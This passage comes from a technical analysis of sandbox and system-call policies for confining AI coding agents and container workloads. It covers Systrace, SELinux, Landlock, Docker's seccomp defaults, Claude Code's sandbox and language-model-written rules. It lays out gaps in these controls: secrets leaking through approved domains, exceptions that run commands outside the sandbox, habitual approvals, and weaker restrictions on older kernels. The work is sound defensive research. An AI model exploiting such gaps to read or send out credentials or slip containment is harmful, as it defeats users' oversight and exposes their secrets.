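Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, describes the training mode of Systrace, the tool on which Watson later demonstrated races. During a training run, Systrace compares each system call with the existing policy. If no statement covers the call, Systrace adds one that permits it with those arguments. Suppose a test runner writes a temporary file with a random name. Systrace records:

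```
fswrite: filename eq "/tmp/report-x81k" then permit
```

The next run will choose a different file name, so somebody has to replace the exact name with a pattern such as `/tmp/report-*`. A pattern that is too wide would also cover other programs' files.

A company that provided Unix accounts used Systrace to confine more than 200 users, with separate policies for about 250 programs. The policies permitted 71 different system calls on average.

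SELinux's `audit2allow` works from log messages. The administrator first makes the program's domain permissive, so the kernel logs forbidden accesses but lets them happen. The tool then writes rules that would have permitted them. If the test runner reads a settings file in the developer's home directory, the log entry (shortened here) and the resulting rule might be:

```
avc: denied { read } comm="pytest" name="settings.json"
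     scontext=test_t tcontext=user_home_t tclass=file

allow test_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The log entry is about one file, but the rule covers every file with the type `user_home_t`, which on Fedora is most of what a user keeps in their home directory. The administrator could avoid this by giving the settings file its own type, but `audit2allow` can't determine which files should share a type.

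AppArmor's profile generator, `aa-genprof`, also lets the program run while the kernel logs accesses the profile doesn't cover. The administrator then reviews each logged access and can permit the exact path, permit a wider pattern or refuse it. For containers, DeMarinis and colleagues note that Podman can trace system calls to build a seccomp filter. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) generates container policies from observed runs and takes the environment into account, which matters because a program can run different code under another configuration.

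Recording gives tighter policies than static analysis but can miss calls. Confine found that Nginx's container needs 160 system calls, while an earlier study that recorded runs had found only 76. Ghavamnia and colleagues found three cases in which a recording would miss legitimate calls. Nginx deletes old cached files only when its cache is full, uses `lstat` only to display a directory listing, and makes two other calls only when it passes open connections to a new version of itself. Recording for longer wouldn't necessarily help, because the cache fills only if visitors request enough different files. *B-Side* (2024), a tool for analysing compiled programs, rejects recording as a way to build lists of permitted calls for the same reason.

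### One recorded test run

Suppose a user records one complete run of a project's tests and turns it into rules about paths and addresses, as Systrace would. During the run, a crash-reporting library reads `.env` and sends its contents to the library's developers. The test runner empties its cache when it is full, but the cache is only half full during this run.

| Operation | In the record | Under the derived policy | What the user wants |
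|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source files and write `build/report.txt` | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Read `.env` and send it to the library's server | Yes | Permitted | Refused |
| Delete old files from the full cache | No | Refused | Permitted |
| Read the developer's SSH key | No | Refused | Refused |

Two of the four results are wrong. A few weeks later the cache fills up, the kernel refuses the deletion, and the tests fail for a reason unrelated to the code. The policy permits the leak, so it causes no visible trouble.

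Recording ten more runs might capture the deletion, but it would not remove the rule that permits the upload, because additional runs can only add rules. A policy from a longer recording therefore breaks fewer programs but may permit more unwanted operations. A recorded seccomp filter would be worse, because permitting `connect` permits connections to any address.

Provos recognised this problem and assumed that the program contains no malicious code and handles only harmless data during training. Systrace can prompt the user about calls the policy doesn't cover. This helps with missing operations, but the upload is already in the policy, so Systrace never prompts the user about it.

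### When the program is an agent's shell

The static tools can only analyze code that already exists. A coding agent's program is a shell plus whatever the model runs or writes, and the model can write, compile and run a program containing any system call after the analysis has finished. A static policy that covers everything the agent might run must therefore allow nearly every system call.

Even without new code, the policy would be broad. If one program starts others, sysfilter can give them all the union of their permitted calls, or start with the union and narrow it each time a program starts another. For an agent's shell, the union covers every installed program, and a single Debian program can need as many as 215 of the 347 calls. Sysfilter also has to know which programs a process will start, but it could determine this for only about 30% of the `execve` arguments in its Debian study.

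DeMarinis and colleagues state that their tool isn't suited to command-line interpreters or other programs that run arbitrary scripts. They also left out tests that required a program to run arbitrary external commands, such as shell scripts that load data into SQLite. Their finding that nothing broke is therefore weak evidence that the tool would work for agents, which routinely run such commands.

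Interpreters cause a similar problem. For a Python program, Confine analyses the Python interpreter and its libraries, so a harmless script and a harmful one get the same filter. *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, by Lei and Shue, criticises the same coarseness in filters for PHP, a language used by many websites, and proposes filters that depend on the program's context and state. A website's scripts usually exist before anyone writes the filter, whereas an agent writes new scripts as it works.

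Chestnut and sysfilter are also designed to protect a benign program that an attacker takes over by exploiting a bug, whereas an agent may run hostile code from the start, for example in a library it has just installed. Confine's threat model is closer to the agent's situation, because it assumes that the attacker already controls the container and wants to escape from it. A derived filter can still help in that case by limiting the parts of the kernel that the attacker can reach.

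Recorded runs don't predict the next task well either. Suppose the user records the agent fixing a bug in `parser.py` by editing a few files, running `pytest` and pushing the changes. If the next bug requires a new library and a change to the test database, the derived policy refuses both. Even when the user repeats a request, the model may edit the file with a different program. A policy derived from a hundred recorded tasks would permit network access and database changes even while the agent corrects a spelling mistake. If hidden instructions misled the agent in one of those tasks, the policy would also permit the actions it took as a result.

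Both methods work better for the fixed programs around the agent, such as those that push commits or remove passwords from test reports. The agent can't change their code, so an administrator can analyse each program once and record its system calls during tests that cover its few functions.

### Policies written by language models

A language model can write rules from written instructions instead of from code or recorded runs. Zheng and colleagues gave the 607 policies about events from their survey to a Codex agent running GPT-5.5. For each one, the agent read the policy sentence, the relevant parts of the repository and a description of ActPlane's rule language, then wrote a rule. It could retry once if the compiler rejected the rule. All 607 rules compiled, two of them on the second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about three cents per policy, compared with an estimated $11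 for a software engineer to write one.

A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Two other language-model agents reviewed every rule and people reviewed a random 100, but the paper doesn't report how many errors they found. The researchers tested behaviour on only 38 rules, which a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, had translated from scratch. The 607 rules therefore show that a model can write valid ActPlane rules, but the evidence that the rules match the original sentences comes mainly from the 38.

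Claude also wrote the policies for FIDES, the 2025 system that did much worse than ActPlane in that test, so a better policy author doesn't explain the gap. Some of Claude's ActPlane rules were too broad, which caused nearly all the wrong interventions, and others were too narrow and missed violations.

One translated rule in the paper is both too broad and too narrow. A project tells agents never to delete data in a certain directory, because it is a live view of remote storage. The ActPlane rule blocks `unlink`, the call that deletes a file, anywhere under `/data/moltbot`. An agent that empties a file destroys its data without triggering the rule. The rule also stops an agent from removing a temporary file it just created there, which the project may not mind. Only somebody who knows why the project wrote the instruction can settle such cases.

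Zheng and colleagues also let a model write and adjust policies during real coding work. They used the 21 of 217 tasks in the OctoBench benchmark that had at least one requirement the kernel could check. The model changed the rules 110 times. Compared with no enforcement, scores rose by 9.9 points for following the user's request and 9.7 for implementation and testing, but only 2.8 for compliance with the rules. A language model did the scoring, and 21 tasks are too few to show much about coding in general.

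In the workplace safety test, the policy generator searched each task description for named files and commands, and for risky categories such as credentials and scheduled jobs. It wrote policies for 303 of the 361 tasks and none for the other 58, whose descriptions named nothing that the kernel could observe. The test's tasks asked for harmful actions, so the generator had to write rules against the request, using general ideas about what is dangerous. A generator that treats SSH keys as a danger sign might also block an ordinary request to replace an old key. Conseca, the system of Tsai and Bagdasarian, instead uses the request as the standard and permits what it calls for.

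The tests of these systems also detect different faults. Conseca's test counts the ordinary tasks that an agent can still finish, so it detects policies that are too strict. Sapien's test detects policies that are too loose by searching for harmful actions that they still permit. ActPlane's test uses a set of recorded violations, so it can show only whether a rule catches the violations that somebody thought of.

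### When a derived policy expresses what someone wants

Provos defines a good policy as one that permits only what a program needs for its "intended functionality". Neither the program's code nor a record of its runs contains that intention. A derived policy can express it only if someone with the authority to decide has compared the policy with what they want and could have rejected parts of it.

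That person needs to understand what they are approving. Most users can judge a statement like "the tests may send the contents of `.env` to this server", but not a list of 71 system calls, because whether `connect` is acceptable depends on the destination. AppArmor's generator comes closer to such a statement with questions about particular files, but a long series of questions encourages the habitual approval that Anthropic found with permission prompts.

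It would be safer to write the goals separately, before deriving the policy, and to treat the derived rules as a draft that has to satisfy them. An administrator can generate SELinux rules from a log and then check them against `neverallow` rules and information-flow goals, as described earlier for the test runner's reports. In the recorded test run, the derived rules would violate the goal that nothing from `.env` reaches the network, and the analysis would identify the rules responsible.

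Goals of this kind reveal unwanted permissions but not missing ones, since few people would think to write a goal about emptying a cache. To find missing permissions, the test needs examples of legitimate work that the policy must permit, as well as violations it must refuse. ActPlane's test had both, but a language model wrote them from the same sentence and repository that the translating model read, so a misunderstanding shared by both models would go unnoticed. Having the user mark even a few examples as right or wrong would add information that neither model had.

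## Default profiles that allow too much, and how rules get loosened

Most people use the default policy that came with their container software or coding agent instead of creating one for each program they run, and change it only when something stops working.

### One filter for every program

A default profile has to work for programs its authors have never seen. If $N(p)$ is the set of operations that a program *p* needs, the profile has to allow at least

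$$\bigcup_{p \in P} N(p)$$

where $P$ contains every program that people might run under it. Supporting another program can only enlarge this set.

Docker's default seccomp filter for containers blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker's documentation describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". Filters that Confine built for individual containers blocked more than twice as many calls.

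Many of the 44 calls would fail in an ordinary container anyway, because they need a capability it lacks, such as the power to mount a disk or set the clock. Docker blocks others because they reach something the container shares with the host, such as the kernel's store of keys, or because attackers have used them to break out. In the pull-request task, the filter lets the agent open `.env`, connect to any server and push to any branch, so it enforces none of the five properties.

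Docker's developers have found it hard to remove permissions from its default profile. In *Merge pull request #33108 from justincormack/revert-seccomp-sockets*, they undid an earlier block on obsolete socket types. A more serious case began on 29 April 2026, when researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the kernel's cryptographic code. Docker's filter allowed AF_ALG, the socket family that programs use to reach that code, and many Linux distributions had no patch ready.

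Docker (2026) describes two attempts to close the route. Version 29.4.2 blocked `socket` calls with AF_ALG as the first argument. A filter can't apply that rule to the older 32-bit call `socketcall`, so the developers blocked `socketcall` altogether, assuming that only old programs used it. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including those written in Go. Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that refuse AF_ALG through either call.

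The replacement depends on how the machine is set up. If neither module is active, the 32-bit route stays open until somebody patches the kernel. On SELinux systems, the rule takes effect only if the administrator turns on Docker's SELinux support, which is off by default according to the release notes of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. Docker's list of blocked calls appears to be out of date, because it still includes `socketcall`.

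The same gap affected AF_VSOCK, a socket family for communication between virtual machines and their host. Docker's filter has blocked it since 2022, when the developers copied the rule from another container runtime in *[20.10 backport] seccomp* (2022). But the 32-bit route stayed open until Docker added AppArmor and SELinux rules in September 2026.

### Containers and domains with almost no restrictions

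Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, doesn't apply even this filter by default, and calls a container without one "Unconfined". According to Kubernetes' *seccomp default* (2021), the developers kept this default so that upgrades wouldn't break existing programs, though they wanted to change it in the long term. They introduced a setting that applies the container runtime's filter to every container that doesn't specify one. The setting became stable in version 1.27, but an administrator still has to turn it on. Tenable's configuration check *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true* flags clusters that leave it off.

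Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), the design document for the setting, lists three responses if a container then fails. The administrator can turn the setting off on that machine, run the container unconfined, or write a custom filter for it. *KEP-2413* recommends the custom filter, which takes the most work.

A privileged container, one that has most of the host's powers, always runs unconfined, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Some products that run agents' code use such containers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products and finds that one, Daytona, always starts its containers as privileged, which switches off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. The operator can't change this setting without patching Daytona.

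*KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers tighten the defaults. Of 150 open-source Kubernetes projects that configure containers, 53.33% set any security options, 25.33% set capabilities, and only 19.33% used the recommended pattern of dropping every capability first. The study didn't count seccomp filters, but projects choose their filter in the same security options, so the nearly half that set none presumably left that choice to the cluster. For ten projects, the researchers also worked out which capabilities the code needs and found that they could remove 55% of capabilities on average. These are public repositories, and a company may add restrictions when it deploys the software.

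SELinux has two equivalents of an unconfined container. One is an unconfined domain, such as Fedora's `unconfined_t`. The other is permissive mode, which administrators can set for one domain or the whole machine. They use it to collect log entries for `audit2allow`. If they make `agent_t` permissive to find out why a test fails, the agent can open `.env` until they change the mode back, and forgetting to do so causes no failure that would alert them.

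### How an exception becomes permanent

A rule that is too strict breaks something, and a rule that is too loose usually doesn't, so people mostly correct rules in one direction:

1. The kernel refuses an operation and returns a short error code.
2. The program prints a message that doesn't identify the rule.
3. The task fails, and somebody looks for a setting that makes it work.
4. They add an exception, which is often wider than necessary because they don't know which rule was responsible.
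5. The task works, so nothing reminds anyone to remove the exception.

Docker's decision to block io_uring produced several examples. The user who reported *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile* saw only the error "operation not permitted". Krasikov tried running the container with no filter, which would have allowed every other blocked call too. That didn't help, so Krasikov asked on a Docker forum how to get io_uring back. In *seccomp_profile*, osmith, a developer on another project, copied Docker's whole 850-line filter to re-enable io_uring in the copy. This keeps most of the protection, but a custom filter replaces the default, so the copy doesn't change when Docker updates its own. A copy made before Copy Fail still allows AF_ALG sockets unless somebody has edited it.

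The 32-bit breakage led to a wider exception. In *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, a user reports that a tool for installing game servers failed with "failed to create socket, error [no name available] (38)". The user's custom filter allowed `socketcall`, which the tool needed, and also AF_ALG, the socket family that Docker had blocked because of the vulnerability. AF_ALG is family number 38, but the 38 in the message was probably Linux's error code for a missing system call. Docker's next version restored 32-bit programs with AF_ALG still blocked, so the AF_ALG exception was probably unnecessary. It remains after the upgrade until the user removes the custom filter, although the new AppArmor rule also blocks AF_ALG on machines that use AppArmor.

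Landlock can make the cause of a failure harder to find, because by default it logs refusals only while the program that restricted itself is still running its own code. An agent's runtime restricts itself and then starts other programs, and refusals to those programs are not logged unless the runtime sets a flag. Salaün recommends the flag only if those programs are expected to comply with the rules, because otherwise the log fills up.

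No published study appears to have tracked how many exceptions are later removed. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of how usable seccomp is for programmers, cites an earlier finding that fewer than 1% of software packages use such mechanisms directly. That figure measures how rarely developers write rules, not how quickly the rules weaken.

### What agent sandboxes allow by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the first row of this table applies only after the user turns it on.

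| Sandbox | Files | Network | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | Commands can read nearly the whole disk and write to the working directory and a temporary directory | No domains until the user approves them | Workspace, nearly; secret, by the network rule alone |
| Codex (December 2025) | Commands can write only to approved directories | No outgoing connections | Workspace; secret, by the network rule |
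| Landstrip 0.3.0 | The same file policy as Claude Code | Most of Claude Code's policy, without lists of domains | Workspace, nearly; secret, by the network rule alone |
| Happy | Access depends on a workspace directory that the user picks | All connections allowed | Workspace, if the directory is a single repository |

The Codex row is based on Willison. Sakkinen wrote Landstrip partly to find out how much of Anthropic's policy Landlock could express. The example in Happy's *sandbox configuration* sets the workspace to `~/Developer`, which would normally hold all of a developer's projects, so an agent could write to every one of them.

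No default in the table covers the test, branch or request properties. Claude Code refuses writes to Git's hooks and settings inside the repository, so if someone has already written a `pre-push` script that checks the branch name, a sandboxed command can't alter it.

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can read `.env` and the developer's SSH keys, so only the network rule prevents it from leaking those secrets. The agent has to push to complete the pull-request task, so the user must loosen that rule. Once the user approves `github.com`, a command can send the password there, much as files left through an approved address in the Cowork incident. Anthropic warns of this risk in its documentation.

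Claude Code has no built-in list of files that sandboxed commands may not read, but the user can write one. Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that the command reads a placeholder and the proxy puts in the real value when it forwards a request to an approved server. This works for a GitHub token but wouldn't work for a database password, because most database programs don't send their traffic through the proxy. The file rules don't cover Claude's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules.

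If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and the user can list commands that always run outside. Suppose a project's tests need a database that runs on the developer's machine. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own private network and can't connect directly to that database, so Anthropic's documentation suggests running the command that needs it outside the sandbox. The test script then has the developer's full access to files and the network. Claude can edit the script, and the documentation advises reviewing it before each run.

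Other settings have wider effects than users may expect. If the user lets Claude Code run `npm run` commands without a prompt, it can also rerun them outside the sandbox without one. A repository's settings file can also exclude commands from the sandbox, unless an administrator or the user has locked the relevant settings.

### What approval rates show

In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic reports usage data showing that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The number of prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox, because commands could run freely inside its boundary.

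Most of an agent's commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which suggests that many approvals were habitual. Ideally, people would read more closely when they get fewer prompts. If users refused 7 prompts in 100, and the sandbox removed 84 of the ones they approved, they would refuse 7 of the remaining 16. Anthropic's later figure of 97% approvals shows no such rise in the refusal rate, though it presumably includes people who never turned the sandbox on.

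Approvals also change the rules. When a command tries to reach a new domain, the user can choose "Yes" for the current session or "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for later sessions. Users who approve prompts out of habit will save rules out of habit too, and a domain allowed while installing one library can still be open months later.

Experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. An interruption can stop an agent that is drifting from its task, but it usually comes too late to stop an upload that finishes in a second.

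One remedy is to make exceptions expire. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, Claude names the servers that a command needs, a second model reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. Another is to leave out any component that can grant exceptions. Anthropic points out that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a misleading prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. In the original version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could make an exception. Anthropic chose this design for people who can't be expected to judge shell commands.

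### The same program on an older kernel

Landlock's restrictions can also weaken without anybody changing a setting. Each version of Landlock can refuse more kinds of operation than the one before, and a program normally requests only the restrictions that the running kernel supports. On a kernel *k*, it enforces

$$\mathrm{Enforced}(k) = \mathrm{Wanted} \cap \mathrm{Supported}(k)$$

The same sandbox can therefore protect one developer's files and leave a colleague's exposed:

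| Restriction | Landlock version needed | What a command can do on older versions, unless something else stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying files | 3 | Erase the contents of the user's files outside the repository |
| TCP connections | 4 | Connect to any server |
| Signals to outside processes | 6 | Stop the user's other programs |
| Local sockets with a path | 9 | Send instructions to Docker |
| UDP messages | 10 | Send data out in name lookups |
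| Namespaces and capabilities | 12 | Reach more of the kernel's code |

Versions before 8 also apply a ruleset only to the thread that requests it and to its later children, so any other threads the runtime had already started would remain unrestricted.

Salaün calls this a best-effort approach. Developers often can't know which kernel their program will run on, and partial protection is better than none. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the guide's example code prints a message and continues. Salaün also warns developers against turning a sandbox off because the kernel lacks a particular bug fix, since this could leave the user less safe. Likewise, a newer kernel doesn't add restrictions that a program never requested, because stricter sandboxing after an update could break the program.

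By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. An administrator can set `failIfUnavailable` to make it exit instead. This suits an organisation that requires sandboxing for security, but it locks out developers whose machines don't support the sandbox.

Best-effort sandboxing, which applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports, makes sense for a document viewer that people would otherwise use with no sandbox. It is riskier for an agent whose runtime skips permission prompts because its commands are sandboxed, since on an older kernel the agent runs with fewer restrictions and no extra prompts. The runtime could instead skip prompts only when the kernel supports the restrictions its guarantees depend on, and treat the rest as best effort. For example, if it guarantees that the agent can't change the contents of files outside the repository, it should not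 skip prompts on kernels without Landlock version 3 or later.
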